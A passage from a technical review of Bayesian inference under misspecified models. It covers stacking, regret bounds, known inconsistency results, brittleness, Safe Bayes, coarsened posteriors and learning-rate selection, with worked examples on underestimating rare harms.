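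Yao and colleagues then added extra copies of N(4, 1) to the list. Each copy received its own share of the prior, so the averaged prediction moved towards N(4, 1) and became worse. Stacking was practically unaffected because the copies added no new combinations.

Yao and colleagues also simulated data that depended on 15 variables and included only one of them in each candidate regression. Stacking had the best average log score across samples of 5 to 200 observations. Even when the candidates included the true model, averaging did worse than most of the other methods in larger samples. They attribute this to the priors within the models.

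An analyst could instead fit a single mixture model, estimating the weights and all the parameters together. In a comparison with three candidate regressions and samples of 4 to 50 observations, the mixture model took about 30 times as long as stacking and predicted less well. But with fewer than about five observations per parameter, stacking's leave-one-out scores were poor and its weights became unstable. Yao and colleagues would rather build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases than use stacking, if that is feasible.

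The score they maximise is computed from past observations, so choosing weights this way needs a justification for predicting future ones. Le and Clarke proved that, under certain conditions, the average leave-one-out loss approaches the posterior expected loss on the next observation as the data grow, for squared error, absolute error and log loss. The weights that minimise the leave-one-out loss therefore also minimise the posterior expected loss in the limit, which gives stacking a Bayesian justification. But the posterior expectation averages over the candidate models, so the theorem offers limited reassurance when all of them are wrong. Le and Clarke also do not extend the result to problems that are M-open in their strict sense.

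They object to requiring the weights to sum to one when stacking point predictions. If an outcome is the sum of two unrelated effects and each model captures one of them, the best weights are 1 and 1, but the constraint reduces them to ½ and ½, which halves the prediction. Yao and colleagues keep the constraint because a combination of probability distributions must itself be a probability distribution.

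### Stacking in 2026

Recent work has extended stacking to new kinds of models. *A Unified Framework for Multiple Exposure Distributed Lag Non-Linear Models* (2026) adapts it to regressions that estimate the delayed effects of air pollution on health. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) applies it to data that vary over space and time. In 50 simulated datasets, its predictions were more variable when the true model was left out of the candidates, but otherwise broadly comparable. The misspecification was mild, since the nine candidates belonged to the same family as the true model. Other work, such as McLatchie and colleagues' predictively oriented posteriors, aims for good prediction within a single model.

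Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, used stacking to combine statistical programs written by a language model. The model wrote 250 candidates from a description of a problem, and they fitted those that ran correctly to the expected annual losses from wildfires, inland floods or hurricanes in 20 US counties. A language model has no special access to the true distribution, so there is little reason to expect any of its programs to be right.

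Averaging gave a single program a weight of 1.000 for hurricanes, 1.000 for floods and 0.998 for wildfires. Stacking split most of the weight between two programs in each case, for example 0.59 and 0.41 for floods. Bhide and colleagues penalised stacking weights that were too far from the averaging weights, so stacking without this penalty might have divided the weight differently.

The more even weights did not clearly improve the predictions. On ten further counties, stacking and averaging had log scores (higher is better) of −5.999 and −5.983 for hurricanes, −177.897 and −177.922 for wildfires, and −370.340 each for floods. The flood score means that both combinations gave some of the actual losses an extremely small probability density. Reweighting the programs can't correct an error they all share, and ten counties are too few to test predictions of rare disasters.

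### A guarantee for any sequence of data

Model averaging has one guarantee that holds even when every candidate model is wrong. On any sequence of data, the total log loss of a Bayesian mixture exceeds that of the best candidate by at most the log of one over that candidate's prior weight. Computer scientists call this excess the regret. Koolen and de Rooij make no assumption about how the data arise, so the result holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

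The proof takes two lines. Let B(x) be the probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence x, and let θ̂ be the candidate with the lowest total log loss on it. Then

B(x) = Σ π(θ) p(x | θ) ≥ π(θ̂) p(x | θ̂)

−log B(x) ≤ −log p(x | θ̂) + log [1/π(θ̂)]

The inequality in the first line holds because every term in the sum is non-negative, and the second line takes minus the logarithm of both sides.

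With two equally weighted candidates, the total regret is at most 0.69 nats, however long the sequence. With a million, it is at most 13.8 nats. The regret also can't be negative, because B(x) is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities and can't exceed the largest of them. The mixture therefore never does better than the best candidate, as Koolen and de Rooij point out. Over a thousand shocks, the 95:5 combination has a total log loss about 420 nats lower than the narrow candidate's, but averaging gives none of that improvement.

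The bound does not limit errors about the probability of harm, because it compares the mixture only with the best-fitting candidate. When that is the narrow candidate, the mixture can meet the bound while giving harm a probability of one in a billion. The wide candidate overestimates the probability of harm, which is the safer error, but averaging gives it almost no weight because it fits the ordinary shocks badly. Taking the larger of the two candidates' probabilities, as later proposals do with sets of plausible models, would preserve the wide candidate's higher estimate.

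The bound also counts the loss from a harmful shock only after the shock has occurred. Such a shock adds at least 18.9 nats to the narrow candidate's log loss, and the mixture then quickly shifts weight to the wide candidate. This shift limits the total log loss over the sequence, but it comes too late for a decision that relied on the earlier estimate.

A stronger guarantee compares the learner with the best fixed combination of candidates instead of the best single candidate. Thomas Cover devised his universal portfolio algorithm in 1991 for dividing money among stocks. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. The algorithm achieves this by putting a prior on the weights and updating it. With two candidates and a uniform prior on the weights, the regret is at most log(n + 1), or 6.9 nats after a thousand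 shocks, which is small compared with the gain of about 420. But if the wide candidate is N(0, 9), even the best fixed combination will usually put the probability of harm at about a third of the true figure, and the guarantee does not require the learner to do any better.

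## Cases in which Bayesian inference fails, 2004 to 2017

A low total log loss does not guarantee that the posterior settles on the closest candidate. Statistical folklore held that it settles there anyway, and theorems such as Kleijn and van der Vaart's supported this for models that met their conditions. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that the posterior can stay away from the closest candidate forever. They had circulated a first version in 2004. (MDL, or minimum description length, is a related method that picks the candidate giving the shortest encoding of the data.)

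### An endless supply of lucky classifiers

A classifier is a rule that predicts a yes-or-no label from an example's features. Bayes' rule requires probabilities, so Grünwald and Langford turn each classifier into a candidate model by assuming that it errs with the same probability on every example. The closest candidate is the classifier with the lowest error rate, paired with that rate.

The list of classifiers is infinite. Suppose one is good, with an error rate of 20%, and the rest are bad. On the 70% of examples called hard, each bad classifier is right or wrong by an independent coin flip. On the remaining, easy examples, every bad classifier is right, so each has an error rate of 35%.

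After n examples, about 0.7n of them hard, a given bad classifier has made no errors with probability 2^(−0.7n), so there is probably about one error-free classifier among the first 2^(0.7n) bad ones. If the prior falls off slowly down the list, roughly as 1/k for the k-th classifier, this classifier's low prior gives it a penalty of about 0.70 bits per example. (A bit is the unit of log loss with base-2 logarithms.) The good classifier has almost no penalty from its prior, but its errors add a penalty of 0.72 bits per example. For large n, the error-free bad classifier has the higher posterior probability, by a factor that grows exponentially. It soon makes errors on new hard examples, but by then another error-free bad classifier has taken its place.

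Any particular bad classifier still loses to the good one in the long run, but the list never runs out of lucky ones.

Grünwald and Langford proved that the classifier with the highest posterior has a 35% error rate in this case, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Predictions that average over the whole posterior can also fail: in a modified version of the problem, their error rate stays near 26% when 20% is achievable. The failure can occur even when the closest candidate has a prior probability arbitrarily close to 1 and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the true distribution.

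The data do contain enough information to find the good classifier. Grünwald and Langford show that another method finds it, using the same prior. The method picks the classifier with the lowest value of

error rate in the sample + √[(log(1/prior) + log n) / 2n]

For large n, this comes to about 0.49 for the lucky classifier and 0.20 for the good one.

They agree that nobody is likely to meet exactly this problem in practice. But when they described the classifiers to three Bayesians and asked how to proceed, all three said they would build the model the same way. A milder result holds for finite lists of classifiers, where Bayesian inference can do worse than the other method until the number of examples reaches roughly the base-2 logarithm of the list's length, which is only about 20 for a million classifiers.

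### Half the points at (0, 0)

Grünwald and Langford conjectured that regression would show a similar but less dramatic failure. Grünwald and van Ommen found one by simulation in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017). In their simplest example, each data point (x, y) depends on a fair coin flip. If the coin lands tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). If it lands heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise with mean 0. The true curve is therefore the line y = 0.

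Each candidate model is a polynomial of degree 0 to 50 plus normal noise with the same variance at every x. The flat line has substantial prior probability. The model is wrong only in assuming constant variance, since half the points have no noise. The closest candidate is the flat line with half the noise variance of the noisy points, and no other curve predicts y with a smaller squared error.

With 100 data points, the posterior had not settled on the flat line. Its average curve overfitted the noise, although less badly than least squares did. The harmful points lie exactly on the true line, so an analyst looking for outliers, a familiar cause of trouble in regression, would find none.

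The longer 2014 version of the paper describes the main experiments. They use 50 or 100 separate input variables instead of powers of x, and the true value of y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. Half the points again have zeros everywhere. As the data accumulated, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables, although four were enough. In the 50-variable experiment, the squared error was about three times that of the closest candidate until there were about 100 observations. The posterior was also overconfident, because its actual squared error was larger than it implied.

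The predictions recovered with much more data, but they needed more of it with 100 variables than with 50. The extra variables did no harm when the noise had constant variance. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many variables. They therefore call the failure an inconsistency, but say they have not proved it.

The same thing happened in Bayesian ridge regression, which uses a single model with all 50 variables and a prior that pulls their coefficients towards zero. There, the posterior eventually concentrates on the closest candidate, but only at sample sizes far larger than a correct model would need.

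The failure occurs with more than one choice of curves and priors. De Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen show it with sines and cosines instead of polynomials in *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*. A uniform prior over the number of variables made no difference in the 2014 experiments. One prior from the regression literature prevented the failure until Grünwald and van Ommen increased the share of easy points. Moving the easy points slightly off (0, 0) reduced the failure but did not eliminate it. Standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing the number of variables, including cross-validation, also had severe problems. A learning rate well below 1 largely prevented the failure.

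### Hypercompression

Bayesian predictions had a large squared error in these experiments but a very low log loss. Up to about 100 observations, their total log loss was lower than that of the closest candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

This happens because the posterior's predictions are a mixture of many candidates, and a mixture can have properties that none of its components has. Suppose the noisy points have variance 1, and the posterior consists of many overfitted curves that all pass through the easy points at (0, 0) and assume a noise variance of 0.05. The mixture's variance at the easy points is then also 0.05. At the noisy points the curves disagree. If their heights there are normally distributed with variance 0.45, around an average that is wrong by about 0.71, the mixture's variance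 is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The mixture's variance therefore changes with x, as the true variance does, although each candidate's variance is constant.

The expected log losses on a new observation, in nats, are:

| Prediction | Noisy points | Easy points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest candidate (flat line, variance 0.5) | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| One overfitted curve (variance 0.05) | 18.92 | −0.58 | 9.17 |
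| Mixture of overfitted curves | 2.07 | −0.58 | 0.75 |

(A log loss can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1.) Each curve has a far higher log loss than the closest candidate, but the mixture has a lower one, because it gains more at the easy points than it loses at the noisy ones. Its average curve is still wrong, with a squared error 50% higher than the flat line's. In this model, a log loss close to the minimum implies a squared error close to the minimum for a single candidate, but not for a mixture.

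Hypercompression allows the posterior to satisfy the general guarantees without concentrating on the closest candidate. A result by the statistician Andrew Barron limits how much worse the Bayesian predictions can be than the closest candidate's in average log loss, but allows them to be better. Hypercompression is also consistent with the rule that a Bayesian mixture can't beat the best candidate on the whole sequence. The best candidate in that rule is the one that fits the particular sample best in hindsight, which in this case is an overfitted curve rather than the closest candidate.

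If the model and prior are right, the probability that the Bayesian predictions beat the true candidate by K nats or more is at most e^(−K), so hypercompression is nearly impossible. In one of the simulations, the predictions were more than 30 nats ahead of the closest candidate after about 90 observations. A lead that large would have a probability below one in ten trillion if the model and prior were right. An analyst with real data cannot make this comparison directly because they don't know which candidate is closest.

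Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some mixture of the candidates is closer to the true distribution than any single candidate, and "benign" otherwise. Only bad misspecification can cause this kind of failure, but it doesn't always. The misspecification is also bad with the narrow and wide candidates for the shocks, but the posterior concentrates on the closer one because with only two candidates there are no overfitted alternatives.

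Even a full recovery would not make the regression model safe, because the closest candidate can understate the probability of rare harms here too. If harm occurs when y exceeds 3, its true probability at a noisy point is 0.13%, but the closest candidate's estimate is about 120 times lower.

### Correcting the noise model

A better model of the noise should remove the regression failure. Grünwald and van Ommen came close to testing this when they fitted the polynomials to the noisy points alone, for which constant variance is correct, and ordinary Bayesian inference then predicted very well. A model with a separate variance at x = 0 would have much the same effect, because the easy points could no longer lower the variance assumed for the others.

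Grünwald and Langford make the same point about classification. Decision trees, for instance, usually have a separate error rate for each leaf, and a large enough tree can represent almost any pattern of noise. But an analyst often does not know how the noise depends on the features, and a model flexible enough to cover every possibility may need far more data.

Adding every mixture of the candidates to the list would turn bad misspecification into benign misspecification, but the posterior might then converge to an unhelpful distribution. Grünwald and Langford describe a case with three classifiers. For each data point, one classifier, chosen at random, is right, and a single coin flip determines whether the other two are both right or both wrong. Each classifier has an error rate of one third and a log loss of 0.92 bits. The mixture closest to the true distribution weights all three equally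 and has a log loss of 0.79 bits. It predicts whatever the majority of the classifiers predict, and the majority is wrong half the time, so its error rate is 50%, no better than guessing.

### Two nearly identical models with opposite conclusions

The failures so far concern one fixed model and a growing sample. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) hold the data fixed and ask how far the conclusions can move if the analyst changes the model very slightly. They mostly measure the change in the model by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

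A small change to the model can move the conclusions as far as the original model allows. For any distance from the original model, however small, if the data are precise enough, some models within that distance give a posterior estimate at or near the top of the range the original model allows, and others give one at or near the bottom. This holds for any number of observations under weak conditions, and for any quantity the analyst wants to estimate, including the probability that X exceeds a dangerous threshold.

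In one simple example, X lies between 0 and 1, and an analyst wants to estimate its mean. Model A has one parameter, θ, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Most of the probability lies near X = 1 when θ is near 1, and near X = 0 when θ is near 0. Model B is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999 it has a narrow gap around X = ½, where the density is a billion times lower than in model A. Because the gap is narrow, the total variation distance between the models is tiny. Both models give a mean of about ½ before any data are observed.

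Now the analyst observes a single value, X = ½, to a precision finer than the width of the gap. Under model A the estimated mean stays at ½. Under model B the observation is almost impossible unless θ is at least 0.999. Such values of θ have a prior probability of only 0.1%, and the observation is unlikely even for them, but their posterior probability is about 99.9%, so the estimated mean is close to 1. A mirror-image model gives an estimate close to 0.

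### Precision and closeness

The example depends on very precise data. If the gap is 0.001 wide and the measurement is accurate only to ±0.01, the gap covers 5% of the values consistent with the reading, so it lowers the probability of the reading by about 5%. The two models then give almost the same answer.

How much precision the theorems require depends on what the analyst has specified. Owhadi and colleagues consider priors that fix how the first k moments of X are distributed (the averages of X, X² and so on) but leave everything else open. For a single observation with precision δ, they prove that the highest posterior estimate of the mean is at least

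1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

where e is 2.718. The highest estimate before the data is ½. With one moment specified, the formula guarantees a higher value only if δ is below about 0.00013. With three moments, δ must be below about 0.0000000002. This does not prove that coarser data are safe, but it shows how demanding the guarantee of brittleness becomes. Owhadi and colleagues themselves suggest that robust inference may need coarser models, and a later method, the coarsened posterior, assumes that the model matches the data only approximately.

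Model B also looks contrived, because its gap sits exactly where the observation fell. Had an analyst chosen the model beforehand, the chance of observing a value in a gap 0.001 wide would have been less than 0.1%. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a search for the worst prior always uses the data, so this objection would also rule out the standard way of checking Bayesian conclusions for sensitivity. They accept that robustness can be measured in ways other than the worst case, such as by how often two models disagree over repeated samples.

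Measuring closeness by KL divergence instead of total variation does not exclude the example. With θ at ½ and a gap 0.001 wide, the KL divergence of model B from model A is only about 0.015 nats, and it shrinks as the gap narrows. This addresses another objection, that total variation is the wrong measure because a billionfold change in density over a narrow interval barely affects it.

Directly limiting how much the probability of the data can vary between distributions works better, but it also limits learning. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with the chance that X exceeds 0.75, which could represent a probability of harm. They consider all priors under which the mean of X is 0.375 on average. Before any data, the highest probability of harm under any of these priors is 50%. Suppose every distribution considered must give the data the same probability as a reference distribution,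 to within a factor of α. If α is 1, the data cannot favour one distribution over another, so the maximum stays at 50% and nobody learns anything. With very precise data, the maximum rises to 80% if α is 2 and to 99% if α is 10.

The effect compounds if the restriction applies to each observation separately. With a factor of only 1.1 per observation, the highest posterior probability of harm is 87% after ten observations and 99.99% after fifty. A cautious analyst who always used the highest probability would soon treat everything as dangerous.

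Small changes to a prior can also help. Suppose the true distribution is not among the candidates, and the analyst moves one millionth of the prior probability onto the true distribution and those immediately around it. The new prior is within one in a million of the old one in total variation. Under suitable conditions, the new posterior converges to the true distribution, while the old posterior can get no closer than its nearest candidate. Owhadi and colleagues count this as a lack of robustness because two almost identical priors lead to different conclusions however much data arrives.

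## Power posteriors and Safe Bayes, from 2011

In the regression experiments of the previous section, the posterior overfitted because the likelihood carried too much weight. The power posterior reduces that weight by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before combining it with the prior:

π(θ | x, η) = π(θ) p(x | θ)^η / Σ π(θ′) p(x | θ′)^η

A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and a rate of 0 leaves the posterior equal to the prior. The log odds between two candidates equal their prior log odds minus the rate η times the difference in their total log loss. The rate therefore affects how strongly the data favour a candidate, but not which one. At a rate of 0.1, a thousand observations move the odds about as far as a hundred would under ordinary Bayes.

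Several researchers found this formula before anyone applied it to wrong models. Grünwald and van Ommen trace it to Vladimir Vovk, who used a version of it in 1990, and to David McAllester and others, who developed PAC-Bayesian theory. That theory bounds a predictor's future error without assuming that any model is true. Statisticians came to the formula through the theory of consistency. In 1991 Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved general theorems about minimum description length that hold for every learning rate below 1 but need extra assumptions at exactly 1. Stephen Walker and Nils Hjort found in 2001 that rates below 1 have a similar advantage for posteriors, and in 2006 Tong Zhang gave an example in which the posterior performs poorly at a rate of 1.

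For a correct model, a rate of 0.99 is low enough for these theorems. Grünwald suggested in 2011 that wrong models may need much lower rates, and in 2012 he proposed a way to find them.

### The central condition

How low the rate must be depends on the true distribution. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, use a requirement called the central condition. Let θ* be the closest candidate. The condition holds at a rate η if, for every candidate θ,

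E[ (p(X | θ) / p(X | θ*))^η ] ≤ 1, with X drawn from P*

The quantity inside the expectation is the factor by which one observation multiplies the odds on θ against θ*. If θ* is the true distribution, the condition holds at a rate of 1, because the average factor is then the total probability under θ, which is 1.

If the model is wrong, the average factor can exceed 1 even though θ is the worse candidate, because a few very large factors outweigh many small ones. Grünwald and Langford's classification example includes bad classifiers with an assumed error rate close to zero. At a learning rate of 1, each new example multiplies such a classifier's odds against the good classifier by at least 1.19 on average, even though its first error will reduce those odds to almost nothing. The average is high because a few of the bad classifiers have, by luck, not made an error yet.

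Lowering the rate brings the average factor down. Suppose it is at most ρ for every bad candidate, where ρ is below 1. After n independent observations, the expected odds on any bad candidate are at most its prior odds times ρⁿ. Adding these up over the whole list gives

expected total odds on bad candidates ≤ ρⁿ / π(θ*)

since the prior probabilities sum to one. The bound shrinks exponentially even when the list is infinite, so lucky candidates can no longer keep the posterior away from θ*.

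A theorem by Grünwald and Nishant Mehta extends this to continuous models. If the central condition holds at a rate η̄ and the prior puts enough probability near the closest candidate, the posterior at any lower rate η concentrates around that candidate. The bound on the remaining distance contains the factor η/(η̄ − η), which is 1 when η is half of η̄ and grows without limit as η approaches η̄.

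Take again the normal candidates with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. If the true distribution is normal with variance σ², and the means of θ and θ* differ by δ, the average factor is

exp[ηδ²(ησ² − 1)/2]

This is at most 1 when η is at most 1/σ². If the true standard deviation is 2, the rate must be 1/4 or lower. The power posterior's variance is about 1/(ηn), so a rate of 1/4 also gives credible intervals the right width. If the true standard deviation is 1/2, the condition holds at any rate up to 4. The data are then less noisy than the model assumes, so it is safe to use a higher rate than the standard Bayesian rate of 1.

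De Heide and colleagues prove that some positive rate satisfies the condition for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Besides some technical limits on the parameters and inputs, they assume that extreme outcomes are exponentially rare and that the model includes the true average outcome for every input. The model can still be badly wrong about the noise, and they suspect that the condition often holds even when the model doesn't include the true averages. The assumption about extreme outcomes is harder to drop, because with heavier tails the average factor can be infinite at every positive rate.

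If N(0, 1) and N(0, 25) are the only candidates for the shocks, the condition holds up to a learning rate of about 0.025. This doesn't make the estimate safe, because the narrow candidate is the one closest to the truth. With that learning rate, after a thousand shocks, the wide candidate typically has a weight of about one in a million, and the estimated probability of harm is about one in nine million, while the true probability is one in 174.

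### The Safe Bayes algorithm

Nobody can check the central condition without knowing P*, so Grünwald's Safe Bayes algorithm chooses the rate from the data:

1. List the rates to try. Grünwald and van Ommen mostly use 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256, each about 21% lower than the last.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order, and before each observation compute the power posterior from all the earlier ones.
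3. Compute every candidate's log loss on the new observation, and average these losses using the posterior probabilities as weights.
4. Add up the averages over the whole dataset.
5. Choose the rate with the lowest total. If several rates tie, take the highest.

In step 3, the usual Bayesian score instead averages the candidates' probabilities and then takes the log loss of the average, so hypercompression improves the score. In the previous section's example, the mixture of overfitted curves would score better than the closest candidate under the usual method. The mixture's Safe Bayes score is 9.17, the expected loss of a single curve, and the closest candidate's is 1.07. No posterior can have an expected Safe Bayes score below 1.07, because no single candidate has a lower expected loss than the closest one.

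The change was essential in the experiments. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose the rate by the usual score, it came out close to 1 and the predictions did not improve. Leave-one-out cross-validation also failed when they scored it by log loss, though it worked with squared error.

The difference between the two scores, called the mixability gap, also helps detect misspecification, because under certain conditions it stays small if the model is correct. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two equally wrong candidates, the posterior is usually nearly certain of one candidate, so a single look at it would not reveal the problem. But the gap grows by a fixed amount each time the numbers of heads and tails become equal. Grünwald and van Ommen expect the gap to grow roughly like √n, much faster than it would under a correct model.

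### Results in regression

On the easy-points data, where half the points lie exactly on the true line, Safe Bayes largely removed the failure. With polynomials and 100 points, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well. With 50 and 100 input variables, it soon settled on the right number of variables, four, and the extra ones hardly affected it. It needed about twice as many observations as it did with a correct model, as one would expect when half the points carry very little information.

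When the model was correct, Safe Bayes predicted slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in model averaging but better in ridge regression. It did better there because the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied, and a lower learning rate gives the prior more influence.

The theory does not quite cover these experiments. Grünwald proved in 2012 that Safe Bayes finds the closest candidate if there is a fixed limit on the ratio between any two candidates' probabilities for the same observation. Normal distributions have no such limit. The theorem also applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, rather than to the latest posterior.

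De Heide and colleagues looked for the same failure in other models, including the Bayesian lasso, a regression method whose prior favours coefficients close to zero. That prior had prevented the failure in Grünwald and van Ommen's setup, but it did not when the inputs were sines and cosines. The prediction errors of the ordinary Bayesian lasso and the horseshoe, a leading alternative, at first rose as data accumulated. Safe Bayes did much better than both. In logistic regression with 25 irrelevant variables, a learning rate of 1/8 gave a substantially lower log loss than ordinary Bayes.

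They also tried two real datasets, daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and nitrogen dioxide levels in London. The mean squared errors were:

| Data | Horseshoe | Ordinary lasso | Safe Bayes lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle temperature | 6.53 | 6.16 | 6.04 |
| London nitrogen dioxide | 1169 | 1201 | 1142 |

Safe Bayes chose a rate below 1 both times and had the lowest error, but its advantage over the ordinary lasso was only 2% in Seattle and 5% in London. The artificial datasets were designed to make ordinary Bayes fail, and these results suggest that real data may be much less extreme. Safe Bayes is also slow because it recomputes the posterior for every observation and every rate.

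Labarthe (2026), in *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified*, adapts the algorithm to networks. Latent space models place each member of a network at a point in space and make links more likely between nearby points. To save time, the algorithm adds the possible links in blocks instead of one by one. It chose a rate below 1 on all six real networks, for example 0.3 for a network of dolphins. But it scores the averaged prediction, which is the version of step 3 that did not help in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions. The low rates show that a more spread-out posterior predicted unseen links better, but they are weaker evidence for Safe Bayes in its original form.

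### Coarsened posteriors

With a fixed learning rate, the posterior still becomes certain, but more slowly. In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015), Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed a posterior that never becomes certain. Their coarsened posterior, or c-posterior, gives the probability of each candidate given that it produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data as in ordinary Bayes.

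How close is uncertain, so the tolerance gets a prior of its own, an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The chance that the tolerance exceeds a distance d is e^(−αd). For large samples, the c-posterior is therefore approximately proportional to

π(θ) e^(−α d(θ))

where d(θ) is the distance between candidate θ and the observed distribution of the data. The sample size does not appear in this formula. Part of the inspiration was approximate Bayesian computation, a technique that simulates data from many candidates and keeps those whose simulated data resemble the real data.

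If KL divergence measures the distance, the c-posterior is close to a power posterior with the rate

η = α/(α + n)

Multiplying this rate by n gives the effective number of observations, αn/(α + n), which approaches α but never exceeds it. With α = 10, a thousand shocks count as 9.9 observations and a million count as just under 10.

The results below are typical after a thousand shocks when the narrow and wide candidates have equal priors. The true probability of harm is 0.58%.

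| Method | Learning rate | Weight of wide candidate | Probability of harm | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 1 | 10⁻²⁴⁰ | 0.0000001% | 6 million times too low |
| Fixed rate | 0.1 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0000001% | 6 million times too low |
| Coarsened, α = 20 | 0.020 | 0.002% | 0.0002% | 2,600 times too low |
| Coarsened, α = 10 | 0.0099 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 12 times too low |
| Coarsened, α = 5 | 0.0050 | 6% | 0.7% | 1.2 times too high |
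| Coarsened, α = 1 | 0.0010 | 37% | 4.2% | 7 times too high |

A fixed rate of 0.1 makes no practical difference, because the log odds against the wide candidate are still about 55. Coarsening with α = 10 reduces them to 5.5, and they stay there as more shocks arrive. The estimate improves greatly but is still too low, and it varies. In a typical sample of a thousand shocks, the wide candidate's weight is between about 0.1% and 1.7%.

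The estimate also depends heavily on α, since the odds are exponential in it. Doubling α from 10 to 20 lowers the estimated probability of harm by a factor of about 200. A value of 5.3 would give the right answer, but only someone who already knew the share of wide shocks could calculate it. An analyst could try setting the mean tolerance, 1/α, to the distance between the model and the truth. The narrow candidate's KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.42, which gives an α of 2.4 and a 2.4% probability of harm. That is four times too high, but it errs on the safe side. However, the analyst cannot work out this distance from the data without a good estimate of P*, which is difficult to get where shocks are rare.

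Safe Bayes would not choose such a low rate for the shocks. Every percentage point of weight on the wide candidate adds an average of 0.0055 nats per shock to the score Safe Bayes minimises, so it favours rates that quickly eliminate that candidate.

### Ways of choosing the rate

Other methods choose the learning rate to get the right amount of uncertainty. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested three of them against Safe Bayes.

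Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker (2017) measure how far the data move the posterior from the prior. They set the rate so that the posterior moves as far, on average, as it would under ordinary Bayes if the closest candidate were true. In the normal mean example, where the true standard deviation is 2 but the model assumes 1, their method corrects too little, because it gives a rate of at least 1/2 in large samples when the right rate is 1/4.

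Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) match the spread of the power posterior to that of a bootstrap, which estimates sampling variation by reweighting the data at random. With a single parameter, their learning rate is J/K, where J is the expected curvature and K is the variance of the slope in the sandwich covariance. This rate gives the power posterior the sandwich variance.

Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin (2019) tune the learning rate directly for coverage. They draw new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, compute a 95% credible region from each, and count how many regions contain the original estimate. If too few do, they lower the rate and try again.

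Wu and Martin's hardest regression problem has four coefficients and noise that depends on the first variable. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 where that variable is in its lowest 5%, 1 where it is in its highest 5%, and 0.1 in between. Over a thousand simulated datasets of each size, the average rates and the coverage of nominal 95% regions were:

| Method | Rate, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 100 | Rate, n = 400 | Coverage, n = 400 |
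|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| Safe Bayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Syring and Martin's method did best, as expected, since it was the only one that targets coverage, although nobody had proved that it works in general. Lyddon and colleagues' method moved the rate in the wrong direction. Only about 5% of observations had the large noise, which probably made K hard to estimate. When the noise varied less, between 0.25 and 1, all four methods had coverage of 89% to 95% with 100 observations. Heavy-tailed noise also caused little trouble, except for Lyddon and colleagues' method, whose coverage was as low as 81%.

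None of the methods worked in another problem, which was to estimate how much a measure such as blood pressure must improve before a patient is more likely than not to feel better. Wu and Martin fitted a logistic regression to data in which the true relationship had a different shape. In the most severe case, coverage fell from between 73% and 75% with 100 patients to between 23% and 29% with 400, because the estimate was converging to the wrong threshold and a lower learning rate only widens the interval around it. When they replaced the likelihood with a loss function that targets the threshold directly, Syring and Martin's method had coverage of 96% with 400 patients, but Safe Bayes reached only 62%.

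### Predictions in larger samples

The rate matters less for predictions than for intervals. A prediction combines each candidate's spread with the posterior's spread over the candidates, and the posterior's spread becomes negligible as data accumulate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that if the posterior concentrates, the predictions at all rates between any two fixed positive values become practically identical to those of the maximum likelihood estimate, whether or not the model is correct.

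In their simplest simulation, they estimated the mean of a normal distribution with learning rates from 0.01 to 100. The distance between the predictions and the truth was almost constant for rates above a threshold that seemed to fall like 1/√n. They conclude that finding the rate that gives the best predictions is an ill-defined problem. With small samples, leave-one-out cross-validation often chose a rate of zero or infinity.

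To illustrate the result with the shocks, let the candidates be all the normal distributions with mean 0, with a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the variance. The prediction for the next shock is then a Student t distribution with ηn degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, especially when the degrees of freedom are few. After a thousand shocks with an average square of 2.2, the predicted probability of harm is 0.0028% at a learning rate of 1 and 0.005% at a rate of 0.1. Reducing the rate tenfold less than doubles the estimate, which is still about 110 times too low.

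The theorem does not cover coarsened posteriors, because they never concentrate. With α = 10, the prediction has about 10 degrees of freedom no matter how many shocks arrive. The predicted probability of harm is 0.12%, about a fifth of the true probability.

The learning rate also matters in small samples, which are common where harm is rare. If an event has not happened yet, the maximum likelihood estimate of its frequency is zero, and a very high learning rate brings the prediction close to zero too. McLatchie and colleagues warn against using the maximum likelihood estimate as a default for this reason. They found that the learning rate could affect prediction quality even with 100 observations of a yes-or-no event.

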